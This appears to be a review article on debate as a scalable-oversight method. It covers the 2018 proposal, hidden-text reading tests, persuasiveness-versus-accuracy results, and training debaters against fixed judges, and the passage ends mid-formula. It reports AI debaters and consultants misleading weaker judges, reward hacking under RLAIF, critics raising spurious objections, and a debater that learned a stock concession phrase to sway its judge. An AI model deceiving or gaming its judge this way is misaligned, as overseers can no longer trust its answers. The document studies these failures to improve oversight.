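# AI debate experiments in which more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate

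## What is measured when an AI is rewarded for convincing a judge?

In AI safety research, debate is a way of supervising AI systems that know more than whoever is checking them. Two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question, or one defends an answer while the other criticises it. A judge, either a person or another AI model, reads the exchange and gives a verdict. The judge usually knows less than either debater. Debaters are rewarded for winning the verdict, whether or not their answers are true.

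Rewarding an AI for convincing a judge looks risky, since misleading the judge may be the easiest way to win approval. The evidence is mixed. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that judges picked the right answer more often as the debaters got better at winning. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had chatbots try to shift people's political opinions with no opponent present, and found that the methods that made a chatbot more persuasive tended to make its factual statements less accurate. Both groups selected an AI's words for their power to convince, but they measured different things, which partly explains why their results differ.

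### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced debate as a safety method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a limit on human supervision. People can train an AI by showing it what to do or, if they cannot do the task themselves, by judging its attempts. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a human judge to find. An opponent as capable as the model that gave the answer might find them.

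In a debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. That agent wins and the other loses. The agent trains by self-play, arguing against a copy of itself, much as programs have learned chess and Go.

The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. If that holds, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, because an equally able opponent can expose anything else. They did not claim to have proved it, and wrote that whether it is true in a given setting is an empirical matter.

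One of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how it can be true. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below a million, and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves must also be false, and Bob names that half. Alice then has to split it and give new counts. After about twenty rounds, only one number is in dispute, and the judge only has to add up the counts along the way and check whether that number is prime.

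A debate of this kind can stay short because it follows only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. In complexity theory terms, if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which is roughly everything a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The same judge checking one agent with no opponent reaches only NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy, but Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original framework assumed the honest side could simulate an AI system for an exponentially large number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest side needs far fewer steps.

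The 2018 paper contains one small experiment, which does not involve language. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Given six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two search programs saw the whole image, committed to rival labels and took turns revealing three pixels each. The honest program won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% when the dishonest program did not have to commit to a label in advance.

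A player in this game could pick misleading pixels but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues thought debate works only if the agents cannot fake the evidence they reveal. They were less sure about the judge, because people tend to assess arguments by what they already believe, which is known as belief bias. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, the opponent may find it hard to change the judge's mind.

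### A reading test with the text hidden

A proper test needs debaters who are more capable than the judge and an answer key for checking the judge's verdicts. These requirements are hard to meet together because questions beyond the judge's ability often have no reliable answer key. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, so that an advantage in knowledge substitutes for an advantage in ability.

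Several of the main experiments use a reading test. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected 6,737 multiple-choice questions for *QuALITY* about long English texts, most of them science fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s. They hired 22 writers, who read each text in full before writing ten four-option questions about it. Other readers then tried the questions, some with 45 seconds for each, enough to skim or search for a keyword, and others with no time limit. A question stayed in the set only if most of the untimed readers agreed on the answer and thought the question unambiguous. The remaining questions that most of the timed readers got wrong form a subset called HARD, which makes up half the total.

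New readers with no time limit, voting in groups of three, matched the official answer on 93.5% of all the questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. So the questions are hard to answer at a glance, but people who have read the story rarely dispute the answers. These readers also marked the most tempting wrong option, the "best distractor", which debate researchers usually set against the correct answer.

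*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) turned these questions into a test of supervision by hiding the story from the judge. In this hidden-text setup, the debaters can read the whole story, but the judge sees only the question, two answers and what the debaters write or quote. A judge who guesses scores 50% on average. Khan and colleagues added software that marks a quotation as verified if it exactly matches the story, and they told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

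In the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, the agents choose their own answers, so both can choose the true one and neither has to lie. In the hidden-text experiments, the researchers assign the sides, and one debater must always defend a false answer. This setup is harsher, but it shows how often a debater can win by lying.

The 2023 study also introduced consultancy, the standard comparison for debate. In consultancy, a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. In some versions the judge can question this consultant, but no opponent ever replies. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes consultancy as a simplified, worst-case form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots on people's ratings. In that kind of training, too, no rival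 model points out an answer's flaws to the rater.

### Judges, claims and answers

"Accuracy" has three meanings in this literature. Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's verdict is correct. Claim accuracy is the share of a persuader's factual statements that are true. Answer accuracy is the share of a model's proposed answers that are correct.

The hidden-text experiments measure judge accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim accuracy instead, because political opinions have no answer key. They used a language model with web search to rate each checkable claim from 0 to 100, and counted claims rated above 50 as accurate. On a sample of claims, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

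A high score on one measure can accompany a low score on another. A consultant defending a wrong answer can quote the story faithfully but leave out the one passage that refutes it, so the judge goes wrong even though every claim is true. Something close to this happened in most of the consultancies that misled the human judges in Khan and colleagues' study. Conversely, two debaters might both exaggerate, which lowers claim accuracy, while their disagreement still leads the judge to the right verdict.

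Answer accuracy is fixed in the hidden-text setup, where the researchers assign the answers and make half of them wrong. It matters when a model proposes its own solution. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge's approval as the reward. With no critic present, the model's reward rose while its answers got worse and the judge got worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The paper also describes a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver's answers improved, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable.

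Judge accuracy in such experiments can be high even when the judge does not evaluate the answers. If a model solves 75% of its problems, a judge who approves everything is right 75% of the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore scored their judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for every combination of verdict and truth and gives no credit for approving everything. The hidden-text experiments avoid the problem because the correct and incorrect sides are balanced.

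### Optimising for approval

Researchers have used three main techniques to make a model more convincing. None of them needs an answer key.

The simplest method, best-of-N, leaves the model unchanged. The model writes N candidate arguments, a scoring model rates how persuasive each one is, and only the top-rated one is used. Khan and colleagues tried values of N up to 32. Hackenburg and colleagues used the same technique for chatbot replies, choosing at each turn from at least 12 candidates the one that a model predicted would change beliefs the most.

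Preference training alters the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes. Arnesen and colleagues used a variant of direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Their model wrote two speeches for the same side at the same point in a debate. The debate then ran to its end from each speech, and the judge's final confidence in that side became the speech's score. Training makes the higher-scoring speech more probable relative to the lower-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Ordinary DPO uses only which speech won, but Arnesen and colleagues also used the difference in scores. With their settings, two speeches that left the judge 80% and 60% confident would give a training target of 1/(1 + e^(−7 × 0.2)), or preferring the first speech about 80% of the time.

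In reinforcement learning, a model acts over many rounds, receives a numerical reward each time and shifts towards whatever earned more. The judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

In this last use, the verdict becomes a label for training another model, so errors in the label carry over into the training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares the labels that a weaker judge gives after reading a debate with those it gives after a consultancy or after seeing the answer alone. The danger in every case is judge hacking, in which a model wins approval through the judge's errors and biases instead of through correct argument.

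### When a higher win rate helps the judge

The persuasiveness of a debater is its win rate, meaning how often the judge sides with it. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues had each pair of debaters argue every question twice, swapping sides. They then converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A debater rated E₁ beats a debater rated E₂ with probability

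1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

None of this requires knowing which answers are correct. With the answer key in hand, though, a researcher can give each debater two ratings, one for arguing the correct answer and one for arguing the wrong one. In self-play the two sides are copies of the same model, and the formula becomes

judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)),

where the gap is the rating for the correct answer minus the rating for the wrong one. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 100 gives 64% and a gap of 200 gives 76%. Lifting both ratings by the same amount changes nothing.

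A hypothetical debater has ratings of 100 and 0, and optimisation adds 300 points in total. The effect on the judge depends on how those points are divided between the two ratings.

| Debater | Rating, correct answer | Rating, wrong answer | Win rate against the original | Judge accuracy in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 0 | 50% | 64% |
| Equal gains | 250 | 150 | 69% | 64% |
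| Larger gain for the correct answer | 300 | 100 | 67% | 76% |
| Larger gain for the wrong answer | 200 | 200 | 70% | 50% |

All three new debaters beat the original about equally often, so someone who saw only the win rates would think they had improved about equally. But the debater with the slightly higher win rate had reduced the judge's accuracy to chance.

Consultancy has no opponent, so judge accuracy is simpler to calculate. It is the average of how often the judge accepts a consultant who is right and how often the judge rejects one who is wrong. If correct consultants persuade the judge 80% of the time and wrong ones 40%, accuracy is the average of 80% and 60%, or 70%. If those success rates rise to 90% and 60%, accuracy is the average of 90% and 40%, or 65%. Accuracy falls because the wrong consultants improved more than the correct ones.

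A high win rate also limits the judge's accuracy in consultancy, but not in debate. A consultant who always convinced the judge would leave accuracy at 50%, since half the assigned answers are wrong, and an overall win rate of 90% caps accuracy at 60%. In a debate one side always loses, so debaters can keep getting more persuasive while the judge gets every question right. At high win rates, then, some of the contrast between the two protocols comes from the scoring, whether or not consultants learn to deceive.

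In either protocol, persuasion helps the judge only if it helps the true side more than the false side. The 2018 assumption amounts to saying that the true side has some advantage. That is enough for debate to beat guessing, but optimising for approval improves the verdicts only if the advantage grows as the debaters get better at winning.

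## Did choosing more persuasive arguments raise judges' accuracy?

AI judges were more accurate when the debaters were better at winning. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of varying skill, from GPT-3.5-Turbo writing a single draft to GPT-4-Turbo using the best of 32 drafts, and had a judge read debates between two copies of each. It is less clear how much of the gain came from choosing better arguments and how much from using better models. The researchers also tested the trend only roughly on people.

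Khan and colleagues won a Best Paper award for this work at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that optimising debaters for persuasiveness helps a judge who cannot see the source text.

### Three rounds about an unseen story

Khan and colleagues used the hidden-text setup with an unusually clear-cut set of questions about science fiction stories. They kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly and most timed readers had got wrong.

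Each debate lasted three rounds. The debaters wrote simultaneously, so neither saw the other's latest argument until the next round. They were told to open with the context a judge would need, attack the opposing case in the second round and answer criticism in the third. They could plan each argument in a private scratchpad.

AI judges tend to prefer longer arguments, so the researchers controlled length. They asked debaters for about 100 words per argument and rejected drafts shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. A consultant argued alone, so it could write up to 300 words per argument. In both setups, the judge read at most 900 words from the models that had seen the story.

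The software that checked quotations ignored punctuation and capital letters. Early versions of the AI judge accepted quotations labelled unverified as readily as those labelled verified, and the judge used the labels only after the researchers rewrote its instructions. Judges did worse when debaters could not quote at all.

Another problem was that models defending a wrong answer often conceded, even when their instructions forbade it, because chatbot training encourages honesty. A concession reveals the right answer to the judge, so it raises accuracy without showing whether persuasive arguments do. Khan and colleagues therefore refined their prompts by win rate rather than judge accuracy, since a debater that concedes loses. They also gave both sides the same instructions and told neither which answer was correct.

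### Selecting arguments without training

Khan and colleagues trained none of the 20 debaters. They took existing models and selected from what those models wrote. (In a side experiment they did fine-tune GPT-3.5-Turbo on winning speeches from debates between people, but the result was still a weaker debater than Claude 2.0, and they left it out of the main comparison.)

Their main method was best-of-N. After the software checked a draft's quotations, the researchers placed the draft in a transcript opposite a dummy opponent that said only that its answer was best. GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story, read the transcript and chose a winner. The draft's score was the probability GPT-4-Turbo gave to the debater's side.

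In the other method, critique-and-refinement, a critic that could read the story wrote several criticisms of a draft. A scoring model picked the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote its argument in response. This raised win rates too, but less than best-of-N did for the same number of calls to the model.

This kind of selection is mild compared with training. The original model would produce a draft as good as the best of 16 roughly once in 16 attempts, whereas training can make a model write things it would almost never have written before.

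### The tournament

The 20 debaters came from four models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. To rate them, Khan and colleagues ran a Swiss-style tournament, which pairs players of similar standing in each round. The four rounds had 40 matches in total, compared with the 190 needed for every debater to meet all the others. Each match covered 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

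The researchers then measured judges' accuracy in self-play on 400 other questions. Some sets of questions suit some debaters, so if the ratings and accuracy scores had come from the same questions, a quirk of those questions could have raised or lowered both.

Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. On the 400 new questions, judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher overall ratings, as expected from this larger advantage.

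A likely reason for the gain in accuracy is the debaters' use of quotations. Stronger debaters used longer quotations and more verified ones, and both best-of-N and critique-and-refinement increased the number of verified quotations. The scoring model gave higher scores to drafts that looked convincing to a reader who didn't have the story. Genuine evidence helps a draft look convincing, and a story usually contains more of it for the correct answer than for the wrong one.

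For the headline comparison, both the debaters and the consultants were GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16. The AI judge in these results is also GPT-4-Turbo.

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | Not tested |

An AI judge that saw only the question and the two answers did no better than chance, so it was not relying on memorised stories. Consultancy barely helped it, while debate closed about 60% of the gap in accuracy between the unaided judge and a judge that could read the story.

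### Judges that played no part in the selection

GPT-4-Turbo both selected the arguments and judged the debates, so the selected arguments might have suited only that model. To check, Khan and colleagues also had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the tournament transcripts. Neither model had been used to select the arguments, yet accuracy rose with debater rating for both.

GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of the three judges and distinguished most sharply between stronger and weaker debaters. In one matchup between GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-8 and GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32, the weaker debater won 18% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 25% with Claude 2.1 and 30% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. A weak judge benefits less from a good debater because it gives the opponent more undeserved wins.

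The researchers also tried using GPT-4-Base, a version of the model without chatbot training, to select the arguments, with GPT-4-Turbo still judging. Accuracy was lower than when GPT-4-Turbo did both jobs, and the link between debater skill and accuracy was weaker. The researchers attributed this to the models' different preferences, but GPT-4-Base also had a strong bias towards one answer position, which would have made it a poor selector for any judge. Still, the result suggests that selection helps most when the selector shares the judge's standards, which may be hard to arrange when the judge is a person.

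### The opposite trend in consultancy

With a single consultant, choosing more persuasive arguments made the judge less accurate. As N increased, consultants' win rates rose more when they defended wrong answers than when they defended correct ones. Across all consultants, including those that used critique-and-refinement, the judge's accuracy fell as the overall win rate rose.

Khan and colleagues fitted a line to these results and to one point they did not measure, 50% accuracy at a 100% win rate. That point is true by definition, but it affects the line's slope, so the individual measurements are better evidence of the decline than the line is.

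Khan and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, which they did not test separately. Companies train chatbots on human ratings, which tends to leave the models good at defending correct answers and bad at defending wrong ones. Choosing among drafts can therefore improve arguments for wrong answers more. Drawing many drafts also gives the model more chances to find a deceptive approach. The judge cannot know beforehand whether a consultant is defending a correct or a wrong answer.

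This cannot be the full explanation, because the same models also argued for wrong answers in the debates, with the same room for improvement, and the correct side gained more. Among the drafts for best-of-16 debates, scores varied more on the wrong side than on the correct side. Picking the best draft can raise the score more when scores vary more, so one might have expected wrong debaters to benefit more.

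The judge's readiness to agree may partly explain why accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. Arnesen and colleagues object that the judge was too agreeable, siding with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. (In their own work, an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with unoptimised consultants 72% of the time.) Suppose a judge accepts 94% of correct consultants and 86% of wrong ones. It agrees 90% of the time but is right only 54% of the time, which is the accuracy Khan and colleagues report for consultancy. Once a judge accepts nearly every correct consultant, further persuasion can only make it accept more wrong ones. The fall in accuracy is then real, but a more sceptical judge might not show it.

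Khan and colleagues also told consultants, but not standard debaters, that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty." This could have made the consultants more willing to mislead, but it probably does not explain the gap between the protocols. The researchers gave the same advice to debaters in an interactive version, in which the judge could ask questions, and human judges were as accurate in that version as in the standard one.

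### Better arguments or better models?

Some debaters in the tournament were stronger because they chose from more drafts, and others because they ran on a better model. The model mattered most, and GPT-4-Turbo generally ranked highest. A trend across all 20 debaters could therefore mean only that more capable models hold more informative debates. That would support using debate to supervise stronger systems, but it would not show that rewarding a given model for persuasion makes the judge more accurate.

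Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts raised win rates. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 won 77% of debates against its single-draft version. Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 won 60% against its own single-draft version. When Khan and colleagues compared only Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo debaters that differed in the number of drafts, judge accuracy still rose with win rate. This is a cleaner comparison than the full tournament, although it still combines two models.

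The best debaters differed little in skill. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 won 50.4% of the time against its best-of-8 version and 50.5% against its best-of-32 version, which suggests that the gains were already tiny after best-of-8. Khan and colleagues report that skill levelled off after best-of-16. They suspect the cause was a setting they had changed for best-of-32, which made the drafts more varied and perhaps too erratic.

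Arnesen and colleagues also object that the relationship between skill and accuracy is ambiguous for debaters at the level of GPT-4. The data can hardly settle this, because with 400 questions the standard error on an accuracy of 76% is about two percentage points. Debaters with nearly equal win rates would have to differ considerably in accuracy for the difference to be detectable. The flat stretch at the top is consistent with the trend either continuing or stopping there.

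In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried the experiment with other models and more kinds of question. They used nine sets of questions, some with a text hidden from the judge and some without. When Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the best of four drafts, its Elo rating rose, but judge accuracy did not rise significantly. They call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, because researchers use best-of-N selection to approximate training with less compute.

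Their test of selection was weaker than the original one and could have missed a small true effect. It used at most four drafts, and the debater's own model picked the most persuasive one by comparing the drafts directly, without the probability scores that Khan and colleagues had used.

In a separate comparison of five debaters, Kenton and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with stronger debaters on questions with a hidden text. The effect was smaller than in the original experiment, and it was less clear that the correct side's advantage grew as debaters got stronger. These debates consisted only of opening arguments, so the debaters could not answer each other.

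The two studies better support the claim that more capable debaters help an AI judge than the claim that selecting more persuasive arguments helps the judge. The evidence for selection comes mostly from Khan and colleagues' comparisons, and it is strongest where the debater had a lot of room to improve.

### Length, position and other biases

A persuasive debater could exploit AI judges' habits, such as favoring longer arguments. In a small tournament, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. Ratings rose with length, so they set word limits, which still allowed arguments to vary from 70 to 150 words. Length is unlikely to explain the main result, though, because best-of-N debaters were more persuasive than debaters using critique-and-refinement, who tended to write more.

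The judges also favoured answers in certain positions. When the researchers swapped answers A and B but kept the arguments the same, a judge sometimes changed its verdict, and GPT-4-Turbo could be more than 98% confident both times. Khan and colleagues therefore had the AI judge read every debate in both orders. This was necessary because, according to Kenton and colleagues, the original order always put the correct answer first, so a judge that favoured the first answer would have looked more accurate than it was.

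Neither bias depends on which answer is true. Once the researchers had balanced the positions, these biases should have weakened the link between persuasiveness and accuracy, so they are a poor explanation for it. They are more of a concern under heavier optimisation, when a debater could raise its rating by writing longer arguments that don't help the judge.

The AI judges were also overconfident and sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions. Taking a majority vote over three GPT-4-Turbo judgements added about four percentage points to accuracy in debate but slightly reduced accuracy in consultancy. Voting cancels out random mistakes but cannot correct a judge's consistent bias.

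### Where the researchers expect the result to hold

Khan and colleagues list several limits of their study. Their debaters had an advantage over the judge only because they could read the story. A future system might instead reason better than its supervisor, or have knowledge that it cannot support with a quotation. The stories were about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) long, whereas a debate about a scientific question might require evidence from a whole literature. The researchers also expect debate to need evidence that the judge can verify, because a debater could otherwise invent a story in which its answer is correct.

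Another limit is that the debaters had been trained to be honest, so part of the correct side's advantage may have come from models being reluctant to lie or unpractised at it. The researchers reduced outright concessions but could not remove a more general weakness at defending falsehoods, and they say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

Khan and colleagues also tried debate without a text hidden from the judge. GPT-4 debated and judged questions from ten standard benchmarks, and on nine of them it was less accurate than when a single model answered without debate. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Reading debates between GPT-4 debaters also did not improve the accuracy of a weaker judge, Claude 2, on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. On harder science questions, the debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to argue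 well. Khan and colleagues concluded that, with the models of the time, debate worked only if the debaters had information the judge lacked, and they recommended trying again with stronger models.

### Was the trend ever measured with people?

The human experiment was large, but Khan and colleagues designed it mainly to compare debate with consultancy. They hired 30 people and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and how clearly they explained their verdicts. They did not select judges by accuracy on the hard questions because a real supervisor would have no answer key. The main test covered 47 questions and produced 953 judgements, and the judges got no feedback on their answers. The 60% figure for unaided judges comes from a separate experiment with 24 other questions.

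Human judges were more accurate than the AI judge in every condition, and they did better with debate than with consultancy. The difference between debate and consultancy was clear when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and borderline when they could ask questions during the exchange (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make them more accurate in debates.

The human judges' confidence also helped show which verdicts were correct. Judges gave each answer a probability, and in debates they tended to be underconfident, whereas the AI judges were overconfident. In standard debates, verdicts given with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate. Combining six people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to as much as 98%.

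Khan and colleagues read every debate transcript that had led a human judge to the wrong answer. In 67% of them, the debater arguing for the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a passage that would have shown the right answer. In 26% it had failed to respond properly to its opponent, and in 25% the judge had misread something or overlooked key evidence. A single mistake could have several causes. These errors suggest that a more skilful debater on the correct side would have helped human judges. They do not show that selecting for persuasiveness would help, because the debater on the wrong side would improve as well.

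To test whether people judge more accurately when debaters are more skilled, the researchers ran another experiment with two weaker debaters. They used Claude 2.1 with best-of-4, which AI judges had rated at 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, rated at −60. The debater in the main test had a rating of 141. People were less accurate with both weaker debaters than in the main test, consistent with the trend among AI judges.

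Human judges' accuracy was nearly the same for the two weaker debaters, even though their ratings differed by 139 points. The better of the two was rated only 62 points below the debater in the main test, yet accuracy clearly differed between those two. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that people and AI judges find different things persuasive. The evidence from human judges covers three debaters rated on a scale set by AI judges, and the strong debater argued different questions from the weaker two.

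Seven earlier rounds of human testing add little evidence that choosing more persuasive arguments raised judges' accuracy. The first round used GPT-4 with a single draft per argument, and later rounds introduced GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-N selection, critiques and new prompts. Across these rounds and the main test, human accuracy in standard debates stayed between 86% and 92%. The questions changed each time, which could hide a modest improvement, and no human experiment varied only the number of drafts.

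For human judges, the advantage of debate over consultancy is well measured, but the claim that accuracy rises with persuasiveness rests on a rough comparison between a strong model and two weaker ones. A more recent study of one-to-one conversations, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), gives some reason for caution. It found that AI models were more persuasive than humans overall but gained less from arguing for the truth. The researchers suggest that the benefit of arguing for the truth may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive, which is the reverse of what Khan and colleagues found among debaters facing an AI judge.

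## Did training models to win debates have the same effect?

Training debaters to win made an AI judge more accurate in one experiment, but only by about four percentage points. Arnesen and colleagues ran it with a small language model, the hidden-text setup and a judge that stayed fixed. Two earlier projects trained models to convince a judge, and neither found clear evidence that this improved the judge's verdicts.

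### Sentences chosen to convince

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) built "evidence agents", programs that could only quote from a passage. Each agent defended one answer to a multiple-choice question by picking the sentences that would make another AI model, the judge, most confident in that answer. Some agents tried every sentence on the judge and kept the most convincing. Others learned, without an answer key, to predict how a sentence would affect the judge. The questions came from two collections of English exams for Chinese students, RACE, which uses formal written texts, and DREAM, which uses dialogues.

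The researchers then showed people a single sentence chosen by an agent, without the rest of the passage. On RACE, when the most persuasive trained agent chose the sentence, people picked the agent's answer 74.6% of the time if it was right and 31.1% of the time if it was wrong. People who saw no sentence picked those answers 52.5% and 15.8% of the time. The sentence therefore raised the agent's success rate by 22 percentage points for right answers and 15 for wrong ones.

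In another test, the agents competed, and people saw the sentences chosen for all the answers together, about a fifth of the passage. On RACE, people answered 66% to 72% of the questions correctly with the trained agents' sentences. They scored about 70% with sentences picked for their resemblance to the question by a simple program that wasn't defending any answer. On DREAM, people did at most slightly better with the trained agents' sentences. With only 100 questions in each test, neither comparison shows a clear benefit from training the agents to convince people.

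AI judges did benefit from reading the agents' selections. A judge trained on short passages got 44.1% of questions right when it read long passages in full, and 50.0% when it read only the sentences that trained agents had picked. But it got 50.2% right when the agents just picked sentences resembling their assigned answers. The judge seems to have benefited from reading a short, relevant selection, whether or not the agents had learned what convinces a judge.

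Persuasiveness and accuracy also moved in opposite directions between two of the agents that tried every sentence. On DREAM, the one that tested its sentences on a larger judge model was slightly more persuasive, with people choosing its answers 52.3% of the time against 50.5% for the other. But it was better at supporting wrong answers and worse at supporting right ones. People who read the pooled sentences from this kind of agent were right 75.0% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the other kind.

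### Debaters based on Claude 2

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an attempt to train models that write full arguments. The debaters were versions of Claude 2, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, and they argued about hidden texts from the reading test that Khan and colleagues used. Each debater wrote one speech without seeing its opponent's, because earlier models at Anthropic had struggled to engage with an opponent over several rounds.

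The training method was reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how strongly the judge preferred one answer. If the judge gave a debater's answer a probability of p, the debater received the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and its opponent received the negative of that. At a probability of 80%, the debater would receive about 1.4 and its opponent about −1.4.

Training made the debaters more persuasive, and choosing the best of several drafts raised their ratings further. But the judge was not noticeably more accurate with the higher-rated debaters. Radhakrishnan thought this was probably because the models of the time had limited abilities.

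Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during the project, but the researchers were also training the judge on the correct answers. The two figures were taken at the start and end of the judge's training and average over all the debaters, weak and strong, so they measure an improvement in the judge. A second judge, trained the same way but shown no arguments, stayed at about 67%.

The researchers trained the judge because, in early runs with a fixed judge, the debater learned a stock phrase that swayed it. When defending a wrong answer, the debater would concede that the right one looked plausible at first glance, then claim that a closer reading favoured its own. The trick stopped being a problem once the judge trained alongside the debater. But this remedy needs an answer key, which real supervisors would lack on the questions that matter most. Radhakrishnan proposed training the judge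 on questions with known answers, then freezing it and moving to a new kind of task.

### A fixed and better calibrated judge

Arnesen and colleagues at New York University kept the judge fixed while training the debaters, so any change in accuracy had to come from the debates. Each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. The judge read all four speeches and gave its confidence in each answer.

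That confidence would serve as the reward, so the judge had to be calibrated, meaning that when it was 70% confident, it should be right about 70% of the time. Unmodified GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. It also readily agreed with consultants, which would have made consultancy look worse than it would with a calibrated judge.

The researchers therefore retrained GPT-4-Turbo to predict human judges' verdicts and confidence levels, using 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from two earlier studies. Roughly a tenth of those human judges may have chosen the wrong answer. The retrained judge was more accurate and better calibrated. It worked best when the researchers used the probability it assigned to each debater's name instead of the percentage it wrote down. They did not train it on an answer key or on speeches by the debaters it would later judge.

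### Learning from branching debates

The debater was Llama 3 8B, a freely downloadable model from Meta that is much less capable than GPT-4-Turbo. It first learned to imitate 2,574 debate speeches. People had written 564 of them, and GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 had written the rest for Khan and colleagues.

The model then trained on debates against itself. For each debate, the researchers picked one side as the target. The model wrote two alternative openings for that side and one for the opponent, which created two versions of the debate. In each version, it then wrote two alternative second speeches for the target side, producing four complete debates for the judge to score.

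Suppose the judge ends up 90% and 70% confident in the target side in the two debates that followed the first opening, and 60% and 40% confident in the two that followed the second. Each opening's score is the average of its two debates, so the first scores 80% and the second scores 50%. A second speech appears in only one debate, so its score is the judge's confidence at the end of that debate. The four debates yield one pair of competing openings and, after each opening, a pair of competing second speeches, for three pairs in total.

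Arnesen and colleagues collected 7,512 such pairs from 1,252 questions and trained the model on them. They used the improved model to produce another 7,512 pairs, combined the two sets, and restarted training from the version that had only learned by imitation.

The training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is low when the model's preference between two speeches matches the judge's:

loss = H(P, P_θ) − α log π_θ(y_w | x)

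P = σ(γ r(y₀) − γ r(y₁))

P_θ = σ(β [log(π_θ(y₀ | x) / π_ref(y₀ | x)) − log(π_θ(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x))])

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The prompt, with the story, the question and the debate so far |
| y₀, y₁ | Two competing speeches for the same side |
| r | A speech's score, which is the judge's average final confidence in that side |
| σ | The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability |
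| γ | How much a difference in scores matters (7 for debate, 10 for consultancy) |
| P | The target: how strongly the model should prefer y₀ to y₁ |
| π_θ, π_ref | The probability of writing a speech, for the model in training and for the fixed starting model |
| β | The strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model (0.5) |
| P_θ | How strongly the model in training prefers y₀ to y₁, compared with the starting model |
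| H | Cross-entropy, −P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ), which is lowest when P_θ equals P |
| y_w | The higher-scoring speech of the two |
| α | The weight of the last term (0.005) |

The paper prints the last term as + α π_θ(y_w). Minimizing that term would make the better speech less likely, but its text describes the term as a small supervised loss that makes the better speech more likely. Such a loss normally has the minus sign and logarithm used here.

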